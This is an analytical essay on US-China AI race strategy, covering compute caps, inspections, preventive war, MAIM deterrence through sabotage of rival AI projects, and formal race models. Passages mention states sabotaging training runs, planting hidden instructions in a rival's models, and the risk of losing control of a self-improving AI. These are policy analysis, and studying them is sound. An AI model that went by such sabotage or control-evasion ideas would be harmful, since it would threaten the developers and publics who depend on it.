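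Lawfare reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It argues that when the two countries are at rough parity, each has to take seriously the possibility of losing the race and being dominated permanently. If both dislike that risk, they should become less willing to race and more willing to cooperate as the finish gets closer. Gan's model leaves out this fear because its governments care only about average outcomes, so the fear would be an additional reason for near equals to sign.

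A margin large enough to make an agreement safe for the leader could also make the agreement seem unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that if export controls and very strong security around model files preserved the American lead, the United States could control the most advanced AI development through domestic regulation, at least in the short term.

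### How much depends on the chosen payoffs

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The game's risks are also milder than those in Gan's simulation, where the chance of catastrophe is 2.3 percent under a 36-month mutual pause and 80 percent in a race.

Adding the simulated risks to the game changes the result. A leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than restart. Its half of control would be worth 2 if it survived the race, but its chance of surviving is only 20 percent, so the expected value is 0.4, less than the 0.6 it would save by not developing AI. The follower can work this out, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from breaking out. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the leader's threat to restart credible, and the agreement can then hold until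 month 10.4.

A lower risk from racing doesn't help much either. If racing carries a 28 percent risk, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but there is less to gain from avoiding a race. The agreement holds for only 0.1 months at the baseline price of monitoring, and for 5.3 months at half that price. The 18.9 months in the main example come from an intermediate risk, high enough to make a race worth avoiding but low enough to keep the threat of resuming it credible.

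Gan also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes it. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits the full 36 months does pass it, but the leader still finishes the dangerous stretch first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. If finishing first is what matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating and the leader has much less to worry about. If a few months of superiority are enough to win a war or disable a rival's computers, the right window to use is the shorter one, which ends when the follower passes the leader. The case for a margin depends heavily on this assumption, and there is little evidence about it.

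### What inspectors learn

In the game, monitoring costs only money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, instead treat the budget for inspections as negligible and argue that the real drawback is what inspectors learn.

In one model of arms control, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring country would rather use the information, by attacking or building up its own arms, than keep the agreement. Sometimes spies and satellites reveal enough, and the countries can make a deal without inspections. Sometimes they need inspections and can find a kind that is safe for both. When no level of inspection meets both requirements, there is no deal, even if both countries would be better off with one.

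Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They never agreed on limits for aircraft, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, and only inspections could have revealed whether they had. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed how few weapons it had in stock.

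The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can verify compliance while limiting what inspectors see. The missiles moved on trucks, so satellites couldn't track them reliably. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized it couldn't accept them itself, since Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and other secrets. The two countries settled on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the others.

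AI data centers are somewhat like warships, since they are large and depend on chips from a few suppliers. AI research is more like the aircraft industry, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. A cap on how many chips a country owns should therefore need less intrusive inspection than a ban on some kinds of research, so it should also be easier for a leader to accept.

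Research inspections would probably expose more of the leader's technical secrets than the follower's, because the leader has more to copy. If inspectors took home the leader's methods, they would speed up copying and shorten the lead that inspections were supposed to protect. China could have other things to hide. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for states that control the press and keep sensitive work in military facilities, since inspectors there may learn about much more than the weapons in question.

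AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to code, internal messages, work logs and records of chip use. In response to the worry that inspectors would learn company secrets, it argues that governments can already steal them. Employees move between companies and share breakthroughs on internal chat, and hackers or bribed insiders could get much of the rest.

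The argument reasonably describes security today, but it is hard to reconcile with a strategy of preserving a lead. Better security is one of the main ways to make a lead last, and the better it gets, the more a leader would lose by letting inspectors in. Only the lead in chips would survive such inspections.

### Who restrains the leader?

An agreement also has to deter the leader. In the main example, Gan assumes that the follower has 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader, and that this window doesn't change as compute grows. If growing compute shortens this window as well, and the leader needs 12 months of full-speed progress to win decisively, the agreement ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. If the leader has to complete the whole 18-month stretch, the agreement still ends at month 18.9.

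A head start makes the problem worse. Suppose that a 12-month lead would be decisive for either country. Two equals would each have 12 months to respond at the start of a pause. But a leader already six months ahead would need only about six more months of progress, which is less than the critical window, so no agreement could start. The margin gives the leader more time to respond to the follower, which is the effect its advocates usually discuss, but it also gives the follower less time to respond to the leader. An agreement needs both sides to have enough time.

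The follower's response to a breakout would also be weaker. In Gan's game, a country that discovers a breakout restarts its own program, which returns both countries to an even race. An even race is plausible when the leader catches the follower. But a follower six months behind with a ninth of the leader's compute would be restarting a race it expected to lose, so its threat to restart might not worry the leader much. The leader would still have reasons to comply, above all the risk of a catastrophe in its own program, but the follower would be relying on the leader's judgment about that risk.

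AI Frontiers suggests that if either country refused inspections, the other could slow it down instead of racing, using export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks that corrupt its training runs. The United States and its allies control most of the equipment needed to make advanced chips, so export controls would be much more useful to the leader than to the follower. A follower that caught the leader cheating would have to depend mainly on sabotage.

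## Does parity remove the reason to strike a rival's AI program?

A follower that can answer cheating only with sabotage may not want to wait until the leader cheats. Political scientists call an early attack of this kind preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects its rival to be much stronger later. James Fearon explained in 1995 that the two sides often can't avoid such a war by making a deal, because nothing will hold the rising state to a promise not to use its strength once it has it. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that this commitment problem is a cause of many wars and is worst when power shifts quickly and by a large amount.

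Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100. The weaker one would win a war 40 percent of the time, and a war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 30 to the weaker country and 50 to the stronger, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives the weaker country between 30 and 50. Now suppose the stronger country is about to get a weapon that will cut its rival's chance of winning to 5 percent. After that, fighting would be worth -5 to the weaker country, and the stronger one could stop sharing. The weaker country therefore does better to attack now unless the stronger one hands over at least 30 in advance.

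If the new weapon cut the chance of winning only to 35 percent, an advance payment of 5 would be enough to keep the peace. A high cost of war also prevents an attack. If war cost each country 50, fighting today would be worth −10 to the weaker country, so it would rather give in. Nuclear-armed states face costs of that kind, which is the main reason to doubt that they would go to war over AI.

A declining state reacts to the change in power that it expects, so a gap that isn't growing gives it no special reason to attack now. The margin permitted under a compute cap could give a rival such a reason if it kept widening the gap in capability. A fixed nine-to-one ratio would leave American research running about three times as fast as China's, but copying limits how far the gap grows. In the simple version of Gan's model, the gap stops growing when copying makes up for the follower's slower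 research, and halving the rate of copying doubles the final gap. A leader that accepted a cap and then tightened its security could therefore look more threatening to its rival than before.

An equal ceiling would remove most of the expected shift in power against the follower. The leader would instead decline relative to its rival as the rival caught up. But the leader would lose only its advantage and would not expect to be dominated, so its reason to attack would be much weaker.

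### How large must a lead be?

A decisive advantage is an AI lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, sets a demanding condition for one: superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task, would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. If AI instead spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, the leader might not gain a decisive military advantage.

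In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review for the think tank IAPS, Oscar Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Militaries can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks, and an attempt to block every launcher with tiny drones would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation. Even so, Delaney thinks it about 70 percent likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.

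Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than what it can do. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, describes the variables that push states toward a preventive attack. The newsletter Import AI summarized the paper as finding that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter added that explaining the stakes to policymakers could therefore raise the risk.

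The leader could try to solve the commitment problem directly. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into the rules governing its AI models that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a model without that safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit, and ordinary international pressure would no longer work on a country with a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is more hopeful. If rivals were sure that the United States would gain such an advantage and use it against them, a credible promise would be hard to make, though perhaps feasible with technical breakthroughs. If they were only worried, partial assurances might be enough to keep them from attacking. A cap could also provide some reassurance, because a rival can count chips more easily than it can judge intentions.

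### How MAIM is supposed to work

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to attack threatening AI projects whether or not anyone adopts their proposal, and they want to use the threat of such attacks as a deterrent.

They argue that if only one country had superhuman AI scientists and engineers, it could quickly develop new weapons, including missile defenses good enough to stop a rival from striking back. The most likely way to gain that lead is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. The country might also lose control of the resulting AI, so a rival would be in danger whether the project succeeded or failed. The rival would therefore try to disable the project first.

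AI programs are currently vulnerable to attack. Data centers are large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground, most labs have poor security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A state that knows its rivals can and will attack its data centers should see little point in seeking dominance.

The responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage that degrades a training run, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally broader hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest responses gives a rival the chance to back down.

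Hendrycks and his coauthors also propose measures to keep the arrangement stable. States should tell each other which projects would provoke them, and distinguish those projects from ordinary services so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs consumer chatbots. They should build data centers far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid hardening AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. Over time, inspections and checks on where chips are would replace some spying.

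MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear superpower would attack because the other could always hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how that protection works. Let a nuclear first strike cost I to launch and succeed with probability π, and let D be the damage from retaliation if it fails. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

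V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With I = 1 and D = 100, a strike with a one-in-ten chance of working is worth launching only if the prize is at least 910. If the chance is nine in ten, a prize of about 12 is enough. When both sides can hide enough weapons to retaliate, π is close to zero and both can safely wait. In that paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide range of tasks, waiting isn't safe because the first country to get an AGI that follows its wishes dominates the other, which cannot retaliate.

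In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept the difference. They write that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because the sabotage comes before the rival has its weapon. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They also present MAIM as a way to stay safe for some years until states can agree on something easier to verify.

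### Equal compute or equal vulnerability?

MAIM doesn't require the two countries to own the same number of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that states strengthen their economies and militaries with AI and keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. A country could follow all this advice while having nine times its rival's compute.

There is a limit on capability, though, because superpowers, in the paper's words, "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". The paper doesn't specify how many months count as large. MAIM looks compatible with a modest lead but not a growing one. Of the futures Anthropic described in May, it prefers the one in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away. That is close to what MAIM's proponents expect a rival to sabotage.

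Unequal compute also makes equal vulnerability harder to arrange. If the leader has nine units of compute and the follower has one, the follower would have to disable eight of the leader's units, or 89 percent, to bring the leader down to its own level. The leader could do comparable harm by hitting far less hardware. To be equally vulnerable, the leader would have to voluntarily leave much more of its program exposed.

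MAIM and the case for keeping a lead conflict most directly over security. Parrack and the AI Futures Project want American companies to use a slowdown to improve it. Delaney points out that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of security, because China needs to be able to monitor American projects and launch effective cyberattacks against them. Otherwise it is left with missiles. A government can't fully follow both pieces of advice, though it might protect model files from theft while leaving its data centers open to disruption.

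### Can rivals see each other's progress?

To sabotage a rival's AI program in time, a state must know when to act. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals often won't know. They can see chips and data centers but not new algorithms, and DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed much less infrastructure than American models, surprised American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come in bursts too short for spies to report, and it is scattered across at least a dozen American labs. Spies close enough to measure a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too.

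Misreading a rival's AI program could be disastrous. If the United States saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistook this for a sprint, it might attack without cause. If it missed a new model architecture, it might act too late. Arnold thinks fear of acting too late would lead states to attack without cause, because each would reason that a suspicious rival was about to attack and try to strike first.

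Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would produce the same fears without MAIM. They add that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology. Their reply is partly right, because a theory that tells states to talk first does no harm if they would panic anyway. But it doesn't show that states would see enough of a rival's program to hold back from striking it.

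Hendrycks and his coauthors expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, which would improve visibility. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when its threat applies. To avoid this, the state would have to threaten targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, and states usually resist that kind of blackmail.

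A compute cap offers another way to avoid a strike, because the agreement would bring inspectors. They would give each side a reliable count of the other's chips but much less information about its algorithms. Inspections would therefore help more with the false alarm over the cloud service than with another algorithmic surprise like DeepSeek.

### Where does the red line lie?

A threat also needs a definite trigger. Hendrycks proposes the point when thousands of AI systems are doing fully automated AI research. MIRI thinks this is about as late as anyone could possibly react, and that the process of AI improving AI might run its course before a rival noticed and responded. Companies could also approach that point by gradually giving AI models more of the research, with no obvious threshold and no single step that justified an attack.

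A line around models that are merely capable of such research would be no easier to enforce. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they can make a finished model much more capable with further training and better tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat. Delaney similarly argues that no rule states what a Russian drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but the uncertainty still restrains Russia.

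These examples are encouraging, but they concern events that everyone can recognize once they happen, such as a power grid going down. A country may not know when a rival's research has become fully automatic, and the rival may be unsure too.

In a RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with many benefits taking years to reach factories or armies. He thinks there may therefore be no moment when one country gains absolute dominance, and so no good reason to attack. He concedes that leaders who expect a sudden jump might attack anyway. A sharp speedup in automated research would also weaken his argument, and MAIM's proponents are right that states can't assume this will never happen.

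MIRI would move the line much earlier, to chip factories or to the amount of compute a country gathers in data centers. An earlier line would delay some benefits of AI, but foreign governments could monitor whether a country had crossed it. A compute cap draws almost exactly this line, and in that sense it answers one of the best objections to MAIM, whether the limits are equal or in a ratio.

### Would sabotage buy enough time?

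MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make the rival worse off even if the project succeeds, for example through sanctions. The lower rungs of MAIM's ladder are denial. In an earlier RAND commentary, Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller pointed out that a country whose project is sabotaged ends up about where it would have been had it never tried. It loses the program, as it would have if it had given in.

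Applying the formula for a nuclear first strike to the race shows why this matters, with π now the chance that the race survives sabotage. If failure brings the racer no further loss, D is zero and the break-even prize is I/π. With I = 1 and a one in ten chance of success, that prize is 10, compared with 910 when failure brings retaliation worth 100. A country that expected to win lasting dominance, or to escape someone else's, would probably take the gamble unless sabotage was almost certain to stop it.

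MIRI doubts that sabotage is anywhere near certain. Developers monitor training closely and can restore the last good copy of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Losing 11 percent of a lab's chips would slow its research by less than 6 percent under the square-root rule. Even if an attack destroyed half the chips, the lab would keep 71 percent of its speed and would take about 20 months to fall six months behind where it would have been. It could also divert chips from customers to replace them. Abecassis reports that in the tabletop exercises he has seen, the two countries sabotaged each other and both kept going, but more slowly.

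Delaney is less pessimistic. Compute is still concentrated in few places, and moving it underground or spreading it out would take time and money. An attacker might plant hidden instructions in a rival's model, or only claim to have done so, and leave the rival afraid to use the model for military purposes. At the extreme, a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could set AI back by years by wrecking electronics across a continent, though few governments would regard that as a controllable step in escalation.

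Hendrycks and Khoja mainly reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined racer. The racer would have to spend heavily on defending its project, which would leave less for research. If it ignored repeated warnings and refused to allow inspections, its rivals would know its intentions and could decide what to do next. They also doubt that a state that expected this treatment would race at all.

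Sabotage could still slow a rival's AI program and reveal how determined its owner is. A cap would make sabotage more effective at both, because a few permitted data centers are easier targets than hundreds, and a country near its limit has fewer spare chips to move into research.

### Would a state risk war?

Physical attacks are the part of MAIM that could destroy a program, but governments also have the best reasons to avoid them. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think the threat isn't believable, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also expect the threat to make both governments nervous, with each watching the other's research for a danger that neither can define.

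Delaney puts the chance that China would expect superintelligence to disempower it at 70 percent. If it did, he gives about a 60 percent chance that China would attack American AI development hard enough to delay it by at least six months. If China attacked, he gives another 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM correctly describes what states will do. The estimates are one analyst's judgment, and Delaney notes that the last two partly depend on each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

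It is unclear whether China would strike an American AI program. No two nuclear powers have fought a major direct war, and China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. But China doesn't trust the United States to respect its sovereignty, and a government will take large risks to survive. China might also agree to limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown, which would make it easier for Washington to back down.

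Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand the stakes. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard an attempt to gain total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defense.

Attitudes toward striking a rival's AI program may already be changing in the United States, the leading country. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August by the Washington think tank CNAS, discusses military strikes on Chinese data centers if China is about to reach AGI first. Its writer, Jacob Stokes, calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported that Stokes wants the government to start preparing. Such proposals have a precedent in 1963 and 1964, when American officials debated attacking China's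 nuclear program.

Talk of strikes also reaches Chinese-language readers. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”,美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), whose headline begins "utterly reckless", quoted the American arms analyst William Hartung's warning that a strike could start a war between two nuclear powers. The article acknowledged that a think tank doesn't speak for the US government, but said that open discussion of strikes poisons the atmosphere.

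Stokes was writing about a country that is months ahead, and he worries about a sudden Chinese breakthrough, perhaps in robotics. So a comfortable lead hasn't removed the thought of striking first, and may even strengthen it, because a leader has more to lose from a surprise.

### Hardening instead of vulnerability

Two RAND proposals reject mutual vulnerability. Mazarr recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs. He also recommends that the United States stay level or better in AI, watch China closely, and disperse and harden its own data centers. He argues that MAIM reverses Cold War logic, because the nuclear peace rested on the certainty that a first strike would fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience. Its strategy is to concentrate on surviving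 whatever rivals do with AI, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

Mazarr's version removes the reward for a first strike but does little about the motive. If the leader's data centers are safe and its capability keeps growing, the follower still fears domination but loses the easier ways of acting on that fear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM-style deterrence would depend on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hardening is safer when the two countries are close in capability, which may be why Mazarr combines it with staying even. Under a lopsided cap, hardening would protect the leader but frighten the follower.

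### Suspicion under an equal cap

While both countries keep to an equal cap, neither has much reason to expect the other to dominate it, so the motive for a preventive strike is weak. The motive returns when one suspects the other of hiding chips or restarting research, and it returns quickly if their capabilities are equal, because a cheater is ahead from the first day.

A government that suspected its rival of breaking out would often be wrong. Suppose the rival has a 5 percent chance of breaking out in any year, and intelligence agencies would catch 80 percent of real breakouts but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of honest years. They would then sound the alarm in 13.5 percent of years, and about 70 percent of those alarms would be false. If inspections cut false alarms to 1 percent of honest years, that share would fall to about 19 percent. Besides catching cheaters, good monitoring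 helps keep governments from attacking countries that haven't cheated.

Inspections also show each country where its rival's declared data centers are, and so which sites to attack. A low cap leaves fewer of them. Under MAIM this is an advantage, because it keeps both programs vulnerable. But it also makes a surprise attack more tempting for a country that plans to break the cap, since it could disable its rival's declared sites and then race alone. Equal vulnerability deters such an attack only if each country could still respond after losing its main data centers.

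Under a nine-to-one cap, the leader would have time to investigate an alarm, because its rival would still be months behind. The follower would have less time and few ways to respond other than sabotage, so it would have the strongest reason to act on weak evidence.

Under equal caps, either country can respond to cheating by restarting its own research and matching the cheater instead of attacking. Parity therefore does more than postpone the danger, as long as a restart works in time. If a short head start is decisive, a restart comes too late, and each government would have to choose between striking on suspicion and trusting its rival.

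## Do close races or lopsided ones make developers cut more corners?

A country that feels threatened by a rival's AI program can hurry its own instead of attacking the rival's, by testing less and moving people and chips from safety to capability. People who want to preserve a leader's margin expect this mostly in close races, where being careful could put either side behind. People who want parity expect it from the side that is already falling behind. Formal models support each view under different assumptions about how hostile the rivals are, what they know and how much a shortcut gains them.

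### The danger of a close race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that later researchers have often used. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

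A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the top team is ahead of the second by a gap of Δ. If the top team chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s − Δ, while letting the top team win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore doesn't undercut the leader as long as

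s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The top team wants as much safety as it can have and still win, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

This matches the solution in the paper. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is zero at parity and disaster is certain. At a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.1, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.1. It gets 0.1 by letting the leader win. At a gap of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. A gap of 0.5 or more makes complete safety possible.

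Parity is the worst case in this model because luck plays no part in the race. If two teams are equal, the one that takes slightly less care is certain to win, so each keeps cutting safety precautions until none are left. In a real race, a small shortcut would raise a developer's chance of winning only a little, so two equal rivals would have reason to stop cutting well before that point. The more general lesson, that a leader can be more careful when its lead is larger, doesn't depend on this result.

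In this model, the follower threatens to gamble but never does, because the leader gives up just enough safety to make the gamble pointless.

### When the follower gambles

In the working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race in which two states learn about a dangerous new technology over time. Their knowledge rises by chance through three levels. At each stage, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The technology is safe at the top level of knowledge. Below that level, deploying the most powerful version a state can build carries the largest risk of a disaster that harms both states.

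A simplified version of the follower's choice shows what matters. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e and a disaster is worth −1. Suppose the follower will lose for certain unless it makes one attempt with the technology it has. The attempt ends the race with probability p, which includes a probability d of disaster. If the attempt fails harmlessly, the follower loses as before. Gambling is worthwhile when

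−d − (1 − p)e > −e,

or pe > d. If the chance of disaster is 10 percent and enmity is 0.5, the follower gambles when its attempt has more than a 20 percent chance of ending the race. A follower with a 40 percent chance would go ahead, while one with a 15 percent chance would give up. If enmity fell to 0.2, even the stronger follower would hold back.

The full model has a similar threshold. A race with a gap is more dangerous than a tie when the product of enmity and the performance of the follower's technology is high. When the product is lower, the follower waits, and a tie is more dangerous. When it is very low, neither state takes any risk. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for some parameter ranges and find by computation that it holds more widely.

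A hostile follower becomes more careful when it catches up because it can then deploy equally powerful technology that it understands better. While it is behind, the risks it takes can also make the leader hurry to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

In this model a very wide gap is often the safest, because a follower with almost no chance of winning has no reason to cut corners. For hostile rivals, a moderate gap is the most dangerous, and a follower that starts far behind has to pass through one to reach parity. An agreement that let the follower catch up slowly could therefore raise the risk for some years before lowering it.

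China, at six to nine months behind, is too capable to count as hopeless. It is less clear whether it could win anything decisive by hastily deploying an AI system weaker than the best American one. If only the most capable system brings a decisive advantage, p is small for China and gambling is a bad bet. If a slightly weaker system could also bring one, for example through cyberattacks, p could be large. The model can't show which case holds, because p depends on how AI turns into power.

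Safety research can also raise the total risk in this model. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, the follower does not deploy its best technology if doing so carries more than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Below that, both states deploy as soon as they can, and the total risk jumps. A leader that shared partial safety results could therefore prompt a follower that had been holding back to deploy. The effect disappears once the technology is safe enough, which favors sharing more safety research, or sharing it together with an agreement not to deploy.

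### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants at random and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and 340 completed the experiment.

In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more each round. Against a rival who chose Safe, Unsafe paid 2.4 units and Safe paid 1, and against a rival who chose Unsafe, they paid 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

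The winner, or each player in a tie, then risked a setback that could wipe out all its earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment.

The data did not support the main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. They chose it 64 percent of the time when the maximum was 10 percent, a treatment the researchers added later. Participants' taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either.

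The 90 percent result is surprising given the payoffs. Over the nine rounds that a race lasts on average, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7 each. Even against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player could do better by choosing Safe once and Unsafe in the other eight rounds. That player would fall just behind but earn 16.6 units, because losers faced no setback.

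The findings about the state of the race come from an unplanned analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. In a version of the analysis without interaction terms, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen it.

The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step further ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe choices, as it did in the version of the analysis without interactions.

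All players started the game level, and a player fell behind only by choosing Safe in more rounds than its rival. Because race position depended on both players' past choices, the experiment can't separate the effect of being behind from the habits of the people who end up there. Fernández Domingos and Han note that their estimates are associations and don't show that one round's action caused the next.

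Governments also differ from these players. The players risked their own small earnings, while an AI disaster could harm both countries. They saw their rival's choice after every round, couldn't negotiate and had the same resources. A laboratory game can show that people match a rival's recklessness even when it costs them money, which makes it more plausible that officials would be tempted to do the same. It is weak evidence of whether China would gamble because it was nine months behind. Matching a rival's recklessness would be dangerous at any gap, and it is a reason to make each side's restraint visible to the other.

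### Would a leader slow down?

The models so far treat safety as something a developer trades for speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study how fast rivals choose to go. They model two firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research and in institutions, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger unless a firm's capability is above the threshold. While the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can occur at any moment and end both firms' profits.

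A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a rate β with its rival's. Whether the firms race depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur above the threshold. Of racing and permanent pacing, only racing is an equilibrium if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), and only pacing is if the hazard is above (1 − g)α. In between, both are equilibria, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

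When the firms pace, the leader slows down or stops while the follower continues at full speed until they are level. They then advance together, no faster than the safety threshold. The leader therefore gives up its whole lead by holding back, and Fudenberg and Koh prove that widening the gap never makes a leader pause if it would otherwise race. In their model, a narrow gap makes the leader more willing to wait because it has less to lose, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues a narrow gap makes the leader reckless.

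The leader also has to trust the follower to stop racing once it catches up. In one example, a leader slightly ahead can race at once or slow down until the follower is level. If the follower would then stop racing, slowing down leads to permanent safety. If the follower would keep racing, slowing down earns the leader about 1.5 percent less than racing at once, which is enough to make a profit-maximizing leader race.

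This model may understate how useful a lead is because it assumes the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. A leader therefore can't use a pause to do more safety research, which was the main benefit of pausing in Gan's catch-up model.

### What rivals know about each other

A cap would bring inspections, from which each country would learn more about where it stands. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this is harmful. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither knows any capability, even its own, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33 percent. If each knows both, it is 42 percent, because teams that know they are close have the strongest reason to cut corners.

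Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find a more mixed effect. States that learn they are far apart compete less, since the one behind may give up the prize, but states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Overall, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, except when a small lead in performance makes victory very likely. A state that doesn't know its rival's capabilities may overestimate them and take risks to win a race it is already winning. The usual example is American fear of a German atomic bomb during the Second World War, when the German project was far behind.

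So inspections are reassuring when the gap is wide and could be alarming when it is narrow, at least if nothing restrains the two countries. An agreement changes this, because each side then needs to know whether the other is keeping it.

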